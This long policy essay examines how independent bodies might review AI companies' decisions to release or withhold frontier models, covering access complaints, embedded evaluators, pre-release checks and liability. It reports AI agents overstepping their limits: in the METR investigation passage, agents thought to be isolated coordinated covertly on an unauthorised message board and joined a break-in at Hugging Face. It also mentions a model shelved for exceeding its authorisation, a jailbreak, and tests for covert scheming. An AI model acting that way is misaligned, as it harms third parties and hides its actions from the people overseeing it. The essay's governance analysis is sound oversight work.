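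The supervisor would be a team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees but paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. It would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who would not report to the chief executive, could halt a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

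Rosenbacke and colleagues leave most of the rules for this power to the second stage, but they list what the rules must cover. The rules would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop, which only the independent body could extend, and there would be a fast right of appeal. Stops would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to join would not fall behind the rest.

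The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, and someone would review them. This rule comes from experience in banking. Switzerland's financial supervisor had expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The supervisor could halt a release but could not require a company to grant access, and a rejected applicant would have no right to complain. A review of the supervisor's inaction would look for stops it should have imposed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognize that fear of blame can lead to needless refusals, and give the example of a surgeon who turns away the sick, but they provide no remedy for people who are wrongly refused.

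Their independent body is also weaker than the rest of the plan requires. An appendix gives it five to seven members, who would read what companies publish about who controls their systems. The members would say publicly whether each answer included a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had. They would not inspect models, certify safety or stop anything. Yet in the main text, the supervisor sends unresolved concerns to this body and relies on it to extend an emergency stop, and both tasks need powers the appendix does not give it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

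### A complaint from start to finish

No one appears to have published a full procedure for complaints about refused access, but existing proposals and ordinary court practice supply most of the parts. A hypothetical case shows how these parts might fit together.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic has signed a contract to follow a review body's decisions. A programmer maintains open-source software that carries test results from laboratories to patient records in 900 hospitals. She asks Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview to search her code for flaws, and the company refuses without giving reasons.

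Anthropic does apply criteria when granting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It had just added healthcare organisations and planned to next prioritise groups including maintainers of critical open-source software. Neither this announcement nor the programme's page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, describes a way to contest a refusal.

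The maintainer sends the review body a complaint of two or three pages, the length Liang and colleagues recommend for an access request. She explains what access she wants, what she would do with it and how she would keep it secure. She has standing because the company turned her down. A hospital that uses her software has a less direct claim, and the body would need a rule on whether the hospital could join the case.

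The body gives the company a week to produce its record of the decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which deals with withholding risky research, contains a suitable form. The people who decide must sign it and write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether controlled access would reduce it, what level of access they chose, and when they will reconsider.

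The company recorded two reasons for the refusal. Her software serves hospitals with 30 million patients, well short of 100 million, and her volunteers share a single login. The company left the space for controlled access blank. If it had kept no record, the body could have assumed that the missing evidence favoured her, as courts sometimes do when a party fails to preserve documents.

The company argues that its detailed security requirements would help an attacker, so the panel reads them in private. An independent technical adviser reads them on the maintainer's behalf and challenges the weak points. The maintainer herself receives a summary.

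This step fails if the company can decide what to hand over. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the US government to secure outside evaluators' access to laboratories after an incident, because the public rarely gets a full account. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration authority settle disputes over access to information, with final and legally binding decisions. They are writing about testing AI systems, but a complaints panel would need the same backing.

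The panel can also measure some of the harm the refusal caused. It has the company run Mythos Preview on her code, using the company's own servers, and run a publicly available model on the same code. Mythos Preview reports 14 serious flaws that the public model does not report. Because such models can invent plausible flaws in sound code, the adviser checks all 14 by hand and confirms nine.

The panel finds that the company could reasonably refuse direct access while the volunteers shared a login. But the company was wrong to treat 100 million people as a minimum, because it had published the figure as an estimate for most partners. It was also wrong to ignore safer forms of access.

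**Remedy.** The company must give her details of the nine confirmed flaws within two weeks and tell her about the login problem. Once she has fixed it, the company must consider her application again. She has not used the model herself, but her hospitals are safer. The decision binds the company, but she could enforce it in court only if the contract gave her that right.

Either side can appeal within ten days. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a contested restriction goes to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision. The same rule would work here. The company can withhold direct access until the appeal ends.

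The whole process has to be quick. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and the Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the best models by six to nine months. If the maintainer won after a year, attackers might already have had a similar model for months.

Just Security's essay on accountability argues that a mechanism that responds only to individual cases after harm has occurred will be too slow for AI, and that oversight bodies should issue guidance in advance. But people can complain about a refusal before any harm occurs, and published reasons in one case can guide the next. Liang and colleagues expected their board to develop shared norms in this way, through a series of decisions.

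### Whether a reviewer could force a dangerous model out

A body that can overturn a refusal might order a company to release something dangerous. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos argued that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn demonstrations of software flaws into fully autonomous attacks. If a panel wrongly ordered Anthropic to publish the weights of such a model, nobody could recall the copies, whereas a company that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later. The panel would also know less about the model than the people who trained it.

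The usual answer is that a panel can order much less than a general release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against both giving unrestricted access with every gain in capability and locking down systems that pose little risk. It would reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations and purposes, and let the provider monitor, slow or revoke their use. Liang and colleagues describe an even more cautious option, in which the developer runs a test for an outside researcher. The hospital maintainer's remedy was of this kind. A body's charter could also bar it from ever ordering a company to publish weights.

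Even vetted access carries some risk. According to Just Security's essay on the governance gap, reports emerged within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement that unauthorised users had got into it. Every additional partner gives intruders another possible way in, and a panel that decides one application at a time may lose sight of the total. The company should be able to argue that it already has as many partners as it can supervise. If a partner admitted by order of the panel caused an attack, the panel's decision would need review, just as Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone to review the supervisor's decisions.

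This answer is much weaker for a model that a company withholds from everyone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authorisation, and choosing careful customers would not have fixed that. Here a panel could safely order the company to give reasons and set a date for a fresh decision, but probably nothing more. A sensible body would therefore have less power over refusals than over releases. It could stop a hosted service outright but only sometimes order access.

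### Secrets and the people who keep them

Review would give more people access to information that attackers want, such as how a company detects misuse or which jailbreaks still work. An attacker might file a complaint to learn why the company had turned him down. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how language models explain denied requests, acknowledges that giving every reason for an access-control denial can help an adversary probe the policy. But it recommends giving every reason when public benefits are denied, because an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may fix that problem, reapply and fail again.

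The hospital maintainer is like the benefits applicant. Telling her about the shared login reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic catches intruders, and without that information she could keep reapplying without success. A panel could therefore disclose reasons that concern the applicant and withhold those that concern the company's defences. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let companies withhold parts of the public summary if they state why and for how long, but never hide that a record exists.

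Some unfairness would remain, because a complainant cannot answer evidence she has not seen, and an adviser who cannot discuss it with her may miss a point she would have spotted at once. The panel's files would also attract spies.

### Capture by the companies under review

The companies might also come to control the body. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers who choose their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and the same would apply to reviewers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies already plan a body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Tech Policy Press criticises the trust that helps oversee Anthropic because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override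 it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose several protections for their independent body. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, only a majority of the other members could remove them, and no laboratory under review would have a seat. No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of the money. That cap requires at least five contributors, and if one of exactly five left, the others would each be paying 25 per cent, which is over the cap. Any of them could therefore threaten the body by leaving. The plan also allows contributions from investors and requires two years of funding to be in place before the first judgement, both of which would weaken the threat.

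Hearing complaints about both releases and refusals might also help keep the body independent of the companies. A body that deals only with releases will spend most of its time with the companies and their safety staff. Rejected applicants would bring it evidence from people with different interests, and some would notice if it always sided with the companies. But large customers could learn to use the complaints process against smaller rivals, so the body would need to track who wins.

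It is harder to keep a supervisor's experts independent of the laboratories than to keep its funding independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a waiting period before a supervisor's staff can take a job at the laboratory they oversaw, but they concede that the people able to do this work have often worked for a laboratory or will later.

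## The case for voluntary review by bodies that companies set up

A review body can bind a company only through a contract or a law, and no frontier AI company is known to have signed such a contract. Supporters of voluntary review would start with what companies will accept now, mainly because legislation is slow. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves slowly compared with AI, which had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

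Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos developed the argument in Tech Policy Press a month later. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which rules on what Meta's platforms leave up or take down, so they have a stake in the reputation of such bodies. They also want legislation, but they argue that a company can bind itself in the meantime. They expect even good laws to trail the technology, because companies release new systems faster than lawmakers can deal with the old ones.

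Voluntary review can also get experts inside a company sooner. A frontier developer holds evidence that it won't publish because attackers or competitors could use it, and an outsider without legal powers can see that evidence only by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an exchange in which evaluators get deep access and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Amodei promised such access on 12 September, and by 15 October a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive it. A legislature would struggle to arrange access that quickly.

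### The conditions that Yoshino and Lemos set

Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to consider independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company has kept to its stated values. They do not discuss decisions to release or withhold a model, so applying their conditions to those decisions is an inference.

The body's funding should be irrevocable, so that the company can't withdraw it after an unwelcome ruling. The body should control its own membership, and members should lose their seats only for cause. They should serve fixed terms, staggered so that the company can't wait for them all to expire and replace the whole panel at once. Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to have a defined remit with a duty to act, and members from different regions and cultures, because AI affects people across borders.

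The body should judge by standards that the company cannot change whenever it is convenient. These might be a charter the company committed to in advance, or international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses. Human rights law covers free expression in detail, so it suits disputes about deleted posts. It would probably help less in deciding whether a hospital programmer should have access to Claude Mythos Preview, where the company's published access criteria would matter more.

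Finally, the body should publish its reasons and distinguish binding decisions from advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both. Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on a particular post but may decline its recommendations on wider policy. An AI company could accept binding rulings on individual applicants but only advice on its general criteria. Releasing a whole model does not fit this division well, because it is a single decision with effects as wide as a policy's.

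### The Trust and the Committee

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body intended to hold the company to its mission. Its appointees now make up a majority of Anthropic's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative", but it falls short of their conditions because it is secretive, its terms are short, and shareholders can override it.

The Trust presumably influences releases through the board. A majority of directors could tell managers to delay a model or offer it more widely, and could replace a chief executive who refused. But any company board has these powers, and directors owe duties to the company as well as to its mission. No public document gives the Trust itself power to decide on a particular model or to hear a rejected applicant's case.

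Under agreements with state attorneys general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that outside evaluators can take disputes about access and redactions to the Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

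The Committee could therefore act on evidence that the public never sees. It is less suited to correcting a wrong refusal, because it has no known procedure for complaints from people OpenAI turned away, and its power to halt releases does not help them. Its members also sit on the board of the organisation that controls OpenAI, so they are less independent of the company than of its managers.

### How far the embedded evaluators have got

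In September Altman promised, as Amodei had, to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

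OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Staff from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

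The table gives the terms as the organisations and press reports described them in October and November 2026.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six staff | Assessing risks | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
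| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Evaluating models and testing them with simulated attacks | Rights more limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six staff for four months | Checking whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then testing its monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
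| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks from December | Checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A report after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they have agreed not to publish results about such models. If they found that OpenAI was using a model too dangerous for internal work, or withholding a harmless one, they could tell the Committee but not the public.

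Apollo faces a different restriction. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. With that right, Apollo can at least tell readers where evidence is missing.

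All the announced tasks concern danger from models or the safeguards against it. None covers whether a company denied access to someone who should have had it.

### What outside reviewers have found

The closest example of outside review after the fact concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published reports on it in August. OpenAI counts an investigation of the incident among its past work with third-party evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the technical contact for both groups. Both therefore worked with the company's cooperation and relied largely on evidence it held.

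METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have learned any of this without the company's records.

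These findings explain what the agents did, but reviewers of OpenAI's decisions would also have to ask why the tests continued for so long. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's account that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If reviewers concluded that a reasonable company would have stopped the tests in May, they would need some way to give that conclusion practical effect.

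METR and Redwood had no known power to order a remedy, such as making OpenAI compensate Hugging Face or change how it tested its agents. California sought a remedy from a court when it sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

In November, METR came closer to reviewing a company's own judgement when it publicly questioned how Anthropic had applied its early warning threshold. Anthropic's August risk report had assessed the danger that its models would speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

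Readers could check less of the evidence behind METR's wider investigation. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

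That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, and McCandlish's explanation suggests the problem will recur, because the facts that best explain a model's danger are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic nevertheless allowed METR to publish a conclusion that drew unwelcome attention to the company's pace of development, and no law had required it to give METR access.

### Paying, dismissing and ignoring the reviewer

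Critics of voluntary review object that the company under review can pay the reviewer, dismiss it or ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei had offered as a model. A bank does not decide whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish has none of these protections or powers.

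Payment may be the easiest problem to fix. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Accenture's independence is more open to question, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such ties between evaluators and the laboratories they assess.

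Even an unpaid evaluator needs access, which the company controls. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work on its premises and decides whether to grant their requests for more material. The pilot lasts six weeks, so OpenAI could end its work with a critical evaluator by declining to arrange another. Transluce says the two sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Evaluators also depend on people inside the company. Korbak was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired, and he has since accused it of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

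Irrevocable funding and fixed terms would protect reviewers from retaliation, but a company could still ignore their findings, and that power is harder to remove through a voluntary agreement. Yoshino and Lemos therefore ask for some decisions to be binding, but none of the announced evaluator arrangements includes this.

Defenders reply that voluntary arrangements develop practices that law can later adopt. The terms of these arrangements have improved in some respects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. By October, METR could publish its findings about Anthropic without approval and challenge redactions openly. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. METR's review the following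 November examined part of that question.

There is also some precedent for voluntary oversight becoming law. New York's clearing house supervised its own member banks before the country had a central bank. It examined banks that were rumoured to be in trouble, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement. Even without a new statute, courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when deciding what counts as reasonable conduct, as BBB National Programs points out.

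Anthropic wants the law to require some outside review. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, would have each frontier developer bring in a qualified outside evaluator to publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, Amodei would go further and let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. He evidently does not think voluntary review can substitute for public authority.

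This reply is convincing for reviews of danger, where evaluators are learning what access they need and how to handle secrets. It offers little to people whom a company wrongly bars from using a system, because no evaluator is yet gaining experience in judging such refusals. Lawmakers who copied current practice would therefore leave these refusals unreviewed.

### How long a voluntary promise lasts

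Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a test of how well a company keeps a promise that only it can enforce. The policy, first released in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic describes the policy as the first of its kind. By early 2025, more than 16 companies had promised to follow some form of safety plan.

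In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional pledge, which had lasted about 29 months. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new exception applies when competitors are close, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and when outsiders would have most reason to want a written promise.

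The change may still have been sensible. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. But Anthropic made that judgement about its own promise, and no outside body could block the change. Under Yoshino and Lemos's conditions, a company could not change the standard merely for convenience. A charter might prevent such changes by requiring the review body's consent to any change, or by applying the old rule to decisions already under way.

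The rewrite also made regular risk reports a central part of the policy, and METR's November review examined one of them. These reports help reviewers find mistakes, but because Anthropic weakened a promise to act, reviewers can demand less of the company when they find one.

Companies can also give less access than they promised. Nine weeks after Altman pledged "employee-like access", OpenAI announced its much narrower programme. Mowshowitz notes that the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI may still widen the access, and Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as useful work that the company had allowed voluntarily.

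METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its current policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. METR can dispute that analysis in public, but Anthropic will decide whether the threshold has been crossed and what it must do as a result.

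## The case for checking models before release, and what can still be undone afterwards

Even a reviewer with full power to overrule Anthropic or OpenAI would start work only after the company had acted. Many people who distrust the companies' judgement would rather have someone else examine a model before outsiders can use it, and stop the release if it fails.

In August 2026, Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, made the case for checking models before release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that a frontier model could help someone build a bioweapon or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, and that some of the harm could be irreversible. He wants the law to require an independent check of whether a model is safe before launch, and to block the release of any model that fails.

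Sexton points out that the United States already vets medicines, nuclear technology and cars before the public gets them. Cars are his weakest example, because American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator relies on later testing and recalls. Recalls work because the maker knows roughly who owns its cars and most owners want the repair. But a developer that has published a model's weights may not know who has them, and a hacker who has a copy doesn't want to replace it with a safer version.

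Assessors need something to examine, and *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group ARI, which favours independent checks, recommends a safety case. Aviation and energy companies already use this method. The developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, sets out the evidence, and lists its assumptions and remaining doubts. A company might argue that a model is safe to offer as a hosted service because classifiers block requests for help with attacks. An assessor could then ask how long the classifiers held out against skilled testers.

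The assessor also needs limits on how much danger is acceptable. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set these limits, with a margin of safety, because companies now largely write their own. Limits that outsiders helped set would be harder for a company to relax as a launch date approached, and would give a later reviewer a standard to judge by.

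### Who would do the checking

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is the obvious candidate. It could use classified information more easily than a private body. But its budget is only $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. He concedes that agencies can be slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the Food and Drug Administration approved only after years of use in Europe and Asia. He also worries that the White House could pressure an office inside the executive branch.

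On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a separate body. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class.

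At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass before deployment in the US market. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, while models below the threshold would be exempt.

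The federal agency that Amodei wants could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, a company in a hurry could skip the check during the voluntary period, which is also when the tests would be least reliable.

Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the plan's influential backers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan such a body, but none is known to have opened.

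Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic member, have proposed giving much of the work to private firms. They released a discussion draft of a broad law, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and introduced one part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in early September. There is no known vote on either measure.

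The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. It would apply to companies that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff. It would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

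The IVO would look for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases. Sexton explains that if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

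This is closer to continuing supervision than to a check before launch. The developer would have to publish a report on each new model, but could do so on the day of release. Sexton objects that neither the bill nor the wider draft requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. A dangerous model could come out in March and not appear in an IVO's report until July, unless the IVO recognised an imminent danger sooner.

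Sexton also worries that IVOs could become rubber stamps, because the companies they examine would pay them. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, replies that IVOs would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work failed. But since the companies would be paying, competition could also favour lenient IVOs. IVOs would probably not take the threat of losing a licence seriously until the department had revoked one or two.

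Under the bill, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it, so the IVO has to consider both. But it would do so only to judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough. If a developer withheld a model whose benefits far outweighed its risks, the assessment would give the IVO no reason to object.

### The voluntary 30-day review

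The federal government already has a voluntary process for checking models before release. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability within 60 days, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". So a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might fall outside the process.

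A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

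The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the gaps this leaves: developers can decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the danger.

A company that takes part in checks before release may still have its model restricted afterwards. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic worked with the government to reduce the risks of Fable 5 and gave it a preview before release. Three days after launch, the Commerce Department restricted the model because of a jailbreak. According to Sexton, the officials who received the jailbreak report had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

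Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The administration has since relied more on companies to police themselves. Those that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced terms do not give the auditor power to block a release.

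### Regulation beforehand or liability afterwards

Economists have long studied when to regulate a danger in advance and when to make people pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits on four factors. A review body, like a lawsuit, acts after the decision, so his factors help to show what it would do badly, even though it is not a court.

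Shavell first considers whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger and the cost of preventing it. If the company does, that favours liability, because the threat of being held liable leaves the company to choose its own precautions, and a regulator might choose worse ones. A developer usually knows its model best, because it has months of test results and may be able to see what users do. But the government may know more about who would misuse the model, from intelligence that no company can see. This factor therefore favours liability less clearly for hacking tools than for, say, a model that gives poor tax advice.

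Liability also works badly when the company cannot pay for the harm. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company can lose only the $20 billion it has, so its expected liability is at most $20 million. Fear of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely, even though the safeguard would prevent four times that much in expected damage.

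Smaller developers have even less to lose. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly outside audits even of a company with just over $50 million in revenue over three years, if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI. A disaster that caused just over $1 billion in damage would cost about 20 times that revenue.

A company may also never be sued, because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. Tracing is a serious problem with AI, since a hospital may never learn that an intruder used a model, let alone whose model it was. With a hosted service, the developer's logs might settle the question if someone can obtain them, but if the intruder ran downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer has no logs.

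The last factor is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money mainly after something has gone wrong, while a regulator must examine safe and dangerous models alike. That usually favours liability, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator would have relatively few to examine. The $100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI is a tenth of the $1 billion in damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic, so the office would cover its budget if it prevented one such disaster every ten years. The harm from delaying releases could easily be larger than the administrative cost, since a month's wait for a model that finds software flaws leaves those flaws open for another month.

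There is good reason to check models for the worst harms before release, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage and the victims may be unable to identify the company responsible. Shavell favoured using both regulation and liability, since regulators miss some dangers and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to deal with those.

His comparison is of little help to people who were wrongly refused access, because it concerns harm that an activity causes, and a company that withholds a useful model usually owes outsiders nothing.

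### What can still be undone

How much a reviewer could undo after a model's release depends on how the company made the model available. The entries in this table are inferred from how each form of release works. They show what is practically possible, whether or not anyone has the authority to order it.

| Remedy | Open weights | Hosted service | Restricted access | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
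| Withdrawal | The developer can take down the file, but copies remain | Possible within hours | Possible within hours if the developer hosts the model | The company can shut the model off |
| New safeguards | Only in later versions, and users can remove them | For all users at once | For all users, with stricter vetting | Tighter permissions and monitoring |
| Notice | A public warning, since the developer may not know who has copies | Direct to customers | Direct to users and rejected applicants | To outsiders whom the model has harmed |
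| Compensation | Possible, but harm is hard to trace | Possible, and logs may help | Possible for victims; a rejected applicant's loss is hard to prove | Possible for outside victims; others who lost out are hard to identify |
| Wider access | Help with computing costs | Restored accounts or regions | Admission, or tests that the developer runs for the applicant | A limited release, if the model can be used safely |
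| Disclosure of evidence | Outsiders can also test the model themselves | Test results, with redactions | Reasons for the applicant | Private disclosure to a reviewer, or a public summary |
| Dated reconsideration | Useful only for the next model | A date to review a suspension | A date to decide the application again | A date for a new decision on release |

Review after release can still come in time for hosted models, because their developers can switch them off. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day the order arrived, and it later brought Fable 5 back with a new safeguard. But withdrawal does not undo what users have already done. An attacker who had used Fable 5 on its first day to find a flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw after the shutdown.

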